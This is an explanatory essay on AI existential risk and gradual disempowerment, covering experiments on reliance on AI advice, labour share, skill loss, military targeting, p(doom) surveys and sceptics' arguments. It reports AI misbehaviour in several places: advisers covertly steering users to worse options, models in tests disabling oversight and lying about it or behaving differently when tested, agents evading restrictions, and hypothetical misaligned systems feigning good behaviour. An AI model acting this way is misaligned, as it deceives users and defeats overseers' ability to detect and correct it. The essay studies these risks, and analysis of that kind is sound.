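Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when people seemed to regret their actions or judgments. A company that trained its models to earn immediate approval could therefore teach them to encourage deference. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's own preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

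Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband, and then does as it suggests, is relying on it heavily, but she can still close the window and ask a friend. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish this kind of reliance from the loss of influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which they describe as more permanent and structural than anything they measured.

### Experts who followed a coin toss

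Professionals might be harder to lead. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 people who practise causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what. Each spent about an hour analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative with an AI agent's help, then recommended whether to expand or end a programme that advised farms.

The analysis involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree, such as how to measure productivity. For each one, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the participants did not know about the toss. If they had made up their own minds, they would have agreed with the agent about half the time, but they agreed 86% of the time. Participants who had already taken a position were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the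 agent opposed it than when the agent supported it.

Afterwards, more than half the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager reading those explanations would have had little idea how much of the analysis the agent had decided.

The evidence about the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's preference on that question shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which could fairly easily be chance. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, also points out that the researchers registered their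 plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This flaw could hardly explain an effect as large as 86% against 50%.

Both options in this experiment were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent's help also improved the work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. An analyst who wants sound results has good reason to keep using the agent, which makes its influence harder to avoid.

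A persuasive human colleague might have swayed the participants just as much. But different colleagues would pull analysts in different directions, whereas a model used by a thousand analysts might pull them all the same way. That would be close to agenda control, even though the model has no plan to control anything. Because of this shared pull, the researchers warn of a false consensus and suggest that agents ask for the user's view first or give the best case for both sides.

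The agent in that trial was honest. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a harsher test by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. They asked 233 people to weigh up financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers were secretly instructed to promote a worse option. These advisers increased the preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, yet between 76% and 87% of the people they misled called them helpful. As with the thumbs-up ratings, users' satisfaction was a poor sign of whether the AI had served them.

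Both experiments measured reliance. Participants had the final say throughout and could have ignored the advice without penalty, but mostly they did not.

### What workers still earn

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence partly because the economy needs their work, so workers' share of income is a natural measure to watch. In the United States it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level* (2026). On another measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

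Most of this decline came before modern AI. Workers' share of national income peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline reflects workers' weaker bargaining power, automation, or changes in how accountants record business income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). AI may explain part of the latest drop, but these figures can't show how much.

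The decline still matters for the theory because it is hard to reconcile with the steady 60% that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even allowing for different measures. It also shows that workers' share of income in a democracy can fall for a quarter of a century without voters reversing the trend, which gives some support to the claim that people may fail to correct a slow loss. But American employers still pay workers more than half of the income they generate, presumably because they need them, so the country is very far from an economy in which workers could be ignored.

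### Skills and shared knowledge

People can take a decision back from AI only if they can still make it themselves. Evidence from medicine suggests they may lose that ability. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload.

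Researchers at MIT found something similar with essays. According to Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, people who had written with an AI model showed less brain activity and did worse once they no longer had it. Only 18 of the 54 participants returned for the session in which the groups swapped tools, so this is weak evidence about writers in general.

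Expertise seems to offer some protection. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals with varying data science experience attempt a hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts finished less, but they more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work. The link between delegation and invalid solutions seems to conflict with the farming trial, where AI sharply reduced serious flaws, but everyone in that trial already knew the subject. One worry is that AI helps today's experts while preventing beginners from becoming experts, but neither study followed people long enough to test this.

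People can lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They still choose where to go and usually get there more reliably. The loss would matter if GPS failed, or if whoever ran it wanted the ships to go somewhere else.

A whole profession could also lose knowledge collectively. MIT describes a theoretical model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, who distinguish general knowledge from knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to understand shares and bonds, but also how much risk she can bear. People usually learn both at once, and some of what they learn adds to shared knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. If an AI agent tells the investor what to buy or the programmer what to type, each saves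 the effort of learning and loses little, but shared knowledge stops growing.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could reach a tipping point. Suppose a profession has 100 units of general knowledge, a tenth of it goes out of date each year, and its members add 10 units a year. The stock stays at 100. A moderately accurate AI might reduce what they add to 7 units a year, and the stock would settle at 70. A very accurate one might reduce it to 5, and the stock would fall towards 50. But suppose learning stops being worthwhile once the stock is below 60. The stock would pass that point in the sixteenth year, after which people would add very little and most of the remaining knowledge would disappear. The more accurate AI would do more harm because it gives people less reason to learn.

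In the economists' model, AI advice becomes useless if the general knowledge needed to apply it disappears. They suggest a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild the stock of knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. A cap would be hard to defend to a patient who wanted the most accurate diagnosis available. This loss of knowledge is less likely if people pool what they know effectively, if professions require training, or if AI produces new knowledge, though the economists think this last effect would have to be very strong.

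For now, the collapse of shared knowledge remains a prediction from a model. Falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, is some suggestive evidence for it. But programmers may be getting their answers elsewhere, and fewer posts do not necessarily mean that they know less.

### Agents that do research and spend money

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at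 list prices.

These figures show very heavy use and rapidly improving ability, but not that agents choose what OpenAI studies. More than half of these tasks still needed a person's help or failed, so someone had to notice which ones. As the success rate rises, researchers will have fewer failures to catch and less reason to look for them, which is how people tend to become reliant on tools they use. OpenAI could measure this by recording how thoroughly its staff check the agents' work as well as how often the agents succeed.

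For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, the research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists about what they want to verify and keep under human control. A scientist who hands over data analysis, for example, needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether anyone can reproduce the result. However, participants in the farming trial also thought they made most of the important judgements, so what people say about their limits is weak evidence of how they behave when busy.

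Agents have also begun to handle ordinary people's money. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. They can browse the web on their own initiative, send email and buy things through any account the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, had attracted more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

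That is quick adoption, but setting up an account is a much smaller step than letting an agent run a household. We would need to know how many people let their agents spend without asking, how much those agents spend, and how often people cancel a purchase. Someone who tells an agent to reorder dog food and reads the receipt has delegated a chore, while someone who lets it choose her insurance and never sees the policies it rejected has given it control over which options she considers. Both can disconnect their accounts the same afternoon, but this would become harder if shops and insurers stopped serving customers without an agent.

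### Maven and the school at Minab

Relying too much on AI could do the most immediate harm in war. Maven is an AI-enabled targeting system from the American software company Palantir. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) covers press reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

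Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*.

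By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Without them, outsiders can't establish how the school got on a list of targets, what the software recommended, who reviewed it and for how long, or what happened to the warnings. Not all the explanations in the press involve AI. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after American intelligence officers had used outdated maps to locate a different building. Outdated information can lead to deadly mistakes without AI, but AI can help an army act on more of it in a day, which leaves less time to find the errors.

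A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. People may have had longer to think about each one, because many teams could have worked at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before. If 20 officers had shared the work evenly around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Whether that is enough depends on what the officer can see. If she has only the summary that recommended the strike, more time may not help her discover that the building has become a school.

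If the press reports are right, the military relied on Maven at Minab, with terrible consequences. That would not show that commanders had lost control of it, since they could have slowed the strikes, demanded newer images or stopped using the system. If Palantir is right, the strike may not even show reliance on AI. It is therefore poor evidence that people have handed over control of war, but it does give a strong reason to publish the records.

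### Testing whether people can take decisions back

Minab also shows a problem with one of Moon and Boudreaux's recommendations. They want policymakers to consider requiring a minimum human presence in the coalitions that make high-stakes decisions, including military ones. If Amodei's account is right, Maven already met such a requirement, because a person made the final decision. The rule would also have to cover what that person knows and how much time she has to decide. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

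RAND's researchers also want to test how new AI models affect human decision-making, as testers already do for cyberattack and biological weapons risks. They want to track over many years who holds decisive power. They are developing "agency audits" for this purpose. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Boudreaux suggests monitoring how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles.

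Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If officials override 1% of recommendations, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped reading. An auditor could find out which by hiding 20 bad recommendations among 1,000. The low override rate would be reassuring if the officials caught 18 of them, but not if they caught two. Airports test their staff in much the same way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans.

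Of the recommendations, testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people comes closest to detecting lost control. A tax office, for instance, could switch off its AI for a week each year and have staff assess a sample of returns by hand. A backlog would show that the office relied on the system. If nobody could do the assessments at all, the problem would be much more serious, but the annual test would at least reveal it while retired staff could still train new ones. The US Naval Academy faced a similar problem after it stopped teaching navigation by the stars, which GPS had made seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015 because of worries about cyberattacks, while there were still people who could teach it.

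## How likely is it, and why do experts disagree?

Published estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, known in the field as "p(doom)", range from below 0.01% to above 99%. Each figure is a judgement, because there are no past cases to count. Much of the range reflects real disagreement, but some arises because people are answering different questions.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

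The most widely quoted figures come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they invited about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Different people saw different versions of the question.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
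| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if AI comes to beat people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The median is the middle answer, so half of each group gave at least that figure. The means are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

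The median answer was 10% for human extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI, and 5% for the same outcome from AI advances in general. These answers are not quite consistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted himself, but describing a specific scenario may have made the outcome seem more likely. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. People who had first seen the odds of some very unlikely events gave much lower numbers.

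Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey. He objected that many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions all got similar answers. That addresses the suspicion that one odd wording produced the result, but all four wordings mentioned extinction, so they can't show what people would have said without the prompt. The mildest version, which asked people to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, had the lowest mean.

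A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers looked very different from the headlines about doom. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who worries mostly about disinformation, which is already happening, could still put the chance of extinction at one in twenty.

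### What forecasters said in 2026

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a more precise question. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The experts gave one answer for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

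| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The pace of progress alone changes the estimate for this century fivefold. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored any pace in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. Someone 90% sure of rapid progress would put it at about 9%.

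None of these figures is the probability of an existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors, so the chance of extinction must be lower. But the question also leaves out permanent disempowerment, which counts as an existential catastrophe too. The figures could therefore overstate or understate existential risk, depending on how likely one thinks the gradual routes are.

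Estimates also depend on who answers. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). AI accounted for about 3 of those percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event almost the same question as Grace and colleagues. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the organisers had added to the question a remark about AI development continuing unimpeded.

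Neither AI researchers nor forecasters have a good record of predicting the speed of AI progress. In 2023, researchers thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026 and helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did win gold by then.

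Anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow AI progress now has a reason to raise it, though a wrong forecast about AI's progress in mathematics doesn't make someone's extinction estimate wrong.

### Individual estimates

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known researchers, but warns that many of these estimates have no time span and use different definitions of "doom". The table adds what each person was estimating, where known.

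| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI doom, no time span |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Above 50% | "The existential threat", no time span |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| Paul Christiano | 20% | Most humans dying within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
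| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in the same period |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% or more | Existential catastrophe, no time span |

Christiano published his two figures together in 2023. The list gives only the 46%, which makes him look more than twice as worried as the 20% would. Hinton's two figures appear side by side in MIRI's introduction to the subject. He has said that the higher one is his own view and that he lowers it to allow for less worried colleagues.

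*The Economics of p(doom)* similarly misdescribes Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. In his book, Ord estimated the chance of any existential catastrophe within a century, including a dystopia that people survive.

Hubinger's 10% figure, from September 2026, covers ten years, which is unusually short. If the risk were the same every year, 10% in ten years would become 65% in a century, while the median researcher's 2023 estimate of 5% in a century would be about 0.5% in ten years. By that rough comparison, his estimate is about twenty times the median. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, he said that current risks are low and that the 10% applies if proper safeguards are missing. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*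 (2026) leaves out that condition. A probability that assumes poor safeguards is a reason to build better ones, and it should be higher than a forecast of what will actually happen.

All these estimates leave out the dangers AI might reduce. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments people give about AI risk, finds several speakers who think AI is more likely to save humanity from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change than to destroy it. In Ord's rough estimate, AI accounts for 10 percentage points of the total risk and everything else for about 7, so even if AI removed every other danger, it would still raise the total by about 3 points. Someone who thinks AI is safer than Ord does could reasonably conclude that it lowers the total.

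### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, gives no probability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts. The contributors included Dietterich and other sceptics, as well as several people who had written about gradual disempowerment or AI-enabled coups. According to the report, expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly", and current systems show early signs of the abilities required for it, but not at levels that would make it possible.

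In their analysis, loss of control requires three things at once: an AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the access to do serious harm. In early 2026 the evidence on ability was mixed. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and lied about it, and they often recognised when someone was testing them. But agents failed on long tasks and lost track of their progress. They also could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which a system would have to do to copy itself.

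Some of this has changed. The report noted that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Williams cites newer work by the research organisation METR that puts the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months. At that rate, agents would manage tasks about seven times as long in December 2026 as in February, rather than less than three times as long at the older rate. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, agents evaded restrictions on real computers. Personal agents with access to email and payments have also reached millions of people, which gives misbehaving systems more opportunities.

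*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still concluded in August that current abilities were insufficient for a loss of control, but it cites the February report for this, so it adds little independent support. The conclusion is probably still right, because no known system has combined these abilities and kept operating despite determined efforts to stop it. But the statement that long autonomous operation is "not yet feasible" is now outdated, and the margin of safety has narrowed.

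The conclusion is also limited in scope, because Bengio and colleagues' chapter concerns AI systems that actively escape control and leaves over-reliance on AI mostly to a separate chapter on human autonomy. The conclusion is therefore weak evidence about whether people could lose control gradually, in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### AI as normal technology

The most influential sceptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set out their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They separate what AI can do from what organisations use it for. One widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this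 make hospitals and other safety-critical users cautious, so adoption lags far behind invention.

However clever an AI system is, it has no power over a hospital or a power station until somebody connects it to them, and people who do this slowly have time to discover what goes wrong. This is a strong argument against sudden catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, so a surprising new ability would not in itself refute their view.

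In their successor essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will probably keep improving quickly. They call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may discover drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They think alignment is only one of many defences, and that resilience is the most neglected. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

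The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 don't refute this, because a computer can check a proof. The original essay's predictions look weaker. It predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that later evidence has falsified some of these predictions. The experiment in which deceptive AI advisers steered people towards worse purchases is also evidence against the prediction about persuasion, though it did not compare the AI with skilled human salespeople.

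The most important dispute is about AI that improves AI. Narayanan argued in a 2026 note that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from an intelligence explosion. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code, but which still need people and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, and he thinks this bottleneck is good for safety. He also concedes that human control could break down if AI builds better AI without people, and he suggests regulating that directly. His optimism therefore depends partly on people choosing to stay in the process, even when a competitor might move faster without them.

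The argument is also less reassuring about the slower routes. Gradual disempowerment could take decades, and cautious adoption doesn't prevent it if every step makes people a little less necessary.

### Is existential risk an ideology?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a paper from the University of Tunis, makes a harsher criticism. It argues that the standard case for existential risk requires AI to improve itself, develop strategic awareness and become lethally misaligned, and that nobody had observed any of these in the sixty years since Good described the intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, a few companies were gaining enormous economic and computing power. El Louadi concludes that talk of extinction serves mainly as an ideological distraction that directs money to a hypothetical problem, lets the dominant companies present themselves as the only ones who can solve it, and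 makes people accept present harms as necessary to avoid a future apocalypse.

The demand for evidence and the suspicion of the companies' motives are both reasonable. But sixty years without an intelligence explosion is weak evidence against one, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do any AI research. El Louadi also cites falling annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were already close to that, so their gains had to shrink.

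The claim that progress shows no sign of acceleration is now out of date. Williams reports METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration. People still direct the work, so nobody has observed the self-sustaining process that Good described. El Louadi acknowledged that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration. El Louadi also classifies misaligned superintelligence as a speculative risk and the concentration of power as an observed one, although concentrated power would also be an existential risk if it became permanent.

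LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. *The Economics of p(doom)* sums up his view as "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". He has argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, and that engineers will make AI safe by improving it gradually, as they did with jet engines. The best model in Gray Swan's cheating tests gives his argument some support, but the worst shows why it matters who "we" includes. Airlines can refuse to buy a dangerous engine, but AI would be as safe as LeCun expects only if every developer of a sufficiently powerful system made it safe.

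### Four disagreements that drive the numbers

People who differ modestly on several questions can reach very different estimates of the overall risk. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the answer to every question above it is yes.

| Question | Sceptic | Worried researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon outperform people at most important work? | 30% | 90% |
| Will institutions give it enough authority to do enormous harm? | 20% | 80% |
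| Will warnings come too late, or change too little? | 20% | 70% |
| Will the damage be permanent? | 10% | 60% |
| All four | 0.12% | 30% |

Each answer differs by at most a factor of six, but when the answers are multiplied together, the totals differ by a factor of about 250. Small differences at each step of Carlsmith's calculation can likewise produce a large difference in the total.

The evidence of 2026 has mostly favoured those who expected AI's abilities to grow rapidly. The sceptics' best remaining argument is that AI performs poorly on open-ended work. That argument would be much weaker if agents began to produce research that experts accepted without knowing who wrote it. Disagreement also seems to be related to how well experts know the safety literature. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, which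 see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who learn them, or people who are already worried may just read more about them.

Institutions adopt AI at such different speeds that no single answer fits them all. Hospitals are slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but AI companies use their newest models almost immediately, and armies may do so in a war. Slow adoption protects much better, at least for a while, against gradual disempowerment, which needs nearly all institutions to adopt AI, than against a sudden catastrophe, which might need only a few careless ones.

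Forecasters expect smaller disasters to come first. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, they thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035. Some expected such events to lead to protective rules before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. Governments can act quickly. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. But the forecasters mostly expected cyberattacks and failures in critical infrastructure, from which people would learn to distrust unreliable software. People might learn much less about a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and nothing about a slow loss of human influence that never produces a disaster.

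The disagreement about whether people could undo the damage is the hardest to resolve with evidence. MIRI's researchers expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, leaving nobody to recover. Kapoor and colleagues expect failures that people survive and can learn from, so they want to invest in resilience. Both could be right about the kind of failure they have in mind. Back-up power and trained staff would help after an infrastructure failure but do little against an opponent that could anticipate and disable them, and we can't infer from past recoveries how people would fare against one.

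## Is getting the technology right the deciding factor?

MIRI's researchers think getting the technology right is the deciding factor. If a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody alive to correct the mistake, survival depends on building superintelligence properly the first time, and problems with wages or elections matter much less. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every AI system did what its developer wanted. Both sides accept that misaligned AI is dangerous, but they disagree about how much danger would remain if AI were aligned.

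### A test with no second attempt

Ord pointed out that people can't learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a very capable AI system may also give no clear warning beforehand. A system with the wrong goal would have reason to behave well only while people could still change it. Years of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and the first serious failure might be one that nobody could correct.

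In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI rely heavily on the argument that developers can practise only on AI too weak to overpower humanity, but their methods have to work on AI strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program reported thruster data in imperial units and another expected metric. NASA could build another probe, but nobody would be left to try again after an AI failure that killed everyone.

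The argument is stronger if AI goes from weak to overpowering quickly, because developers then have little time to study the systems in between. MIRI points to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself in three days to play far better than any human. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times and know at once who won, whereas it could not practice seizing power over a country in this way.

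In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepted Yudkowsky's point that there may be a critical try at which failure is final, but argued that people can learn useful things before it. The July 2026 break-ins give him some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic learned a good deal from them, and Anthropic could rerun one of its incidents as a simulation. However, models often recognise tests, so what developers learn from a test may not apply when the stakes are real.

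One success might not be enough either. Suppose ten developers each build such a system, each with a 95% chance of aligning it. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. The odds would be better if the first aligned systems helped people align later ones.

### What aligned AI might solve

The prospect of such help is the other main reason to put alignment first. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson imagines millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human, working on alignment for years while gradual disempowerment unfolds. He doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long under these conditions. If the systems were aligned enough to work honestly on the problem, each generation could improve the next. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of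 power-seeking AI. He allows that partial alignment might persist, for instance if the systems were merely uninterested in helping.

Aligned AI could also tell a president that his policies were heading for disaster, or help rival governments to negotiate. Davidson therefore suggests postponing most work on gradual disempowerment until people can watch it happen and have better tools. This makes sense if the problem can still be fixed by then, but not if the people who need the tools have already lost the power to use them.

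Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a more drastic form of help, in which people let AI do virtually all the work of building aligned successors, dealing with outside dangers and making strategic decisions. The article recommends doing this with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. These systems must not be scheming against the people who trust them, so the one-try problem remains, but people would face it with a weaker system that they have a better chance of checking.

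### Obedient AI in many hands

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how people could solve the technical problem and still face disaster. It predicts that the first generally capable systems will take orders from whoever controls them. If nobody stops others from building such systems, more and more groups will acquire one. Each group could have its system secretly improve itself and the group's weapons, and the first to attack would probably win. Even rulers who wanted peace would have to fear an attack. A later note in the post adds that the first groups with such systems would probably try to stop the spread, even at great risk. That might prevent the war, but only by giving those groups enormous power.

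The outcome depends heavily on whether the rivals expect to deal with each other again. In the example of two firms deciding whether to keep human review, each firm got 3 points when both cooperated, 4 when it alone cheated, and 2 when both stopped cooperating. Suppose they play repeatedly, and one act of cheating ends cooperation for good. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a firm can expect 30 points in total from cooperating and 22 from cheating. If the chance is only 10%, it can expect about 3.3 from cooperating and 4.2 from cheating. Cooperation is the better choice whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

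Davidson is optimistic partly because he thinks leaders with powerful AI would very likely be in a repeated game. The sudden-attack scenario assumes that the first strike ends the game. Nuclear powers have avoided full-scale war with one another partly because neither side could be sure of destroying the other's ability to retaliate. Whether advanced AI would give an attacker that certainty is unknown, and better alignment would not prevent it from doing so.

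### How much risk would alignment remove?

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *m* be the chance that people build powerful AI that is misaligned, *a* the chance of an existential catastrophe if they do, and *b* the chance of one if the AI is aligned. Then

risk = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

Solving alignment means reducing *m* to zero, which leaves a risk of *b*. The table compares solving alignment with halving *b* through safer institutions, using invented values of 30% for *m* and 40% for *a*.

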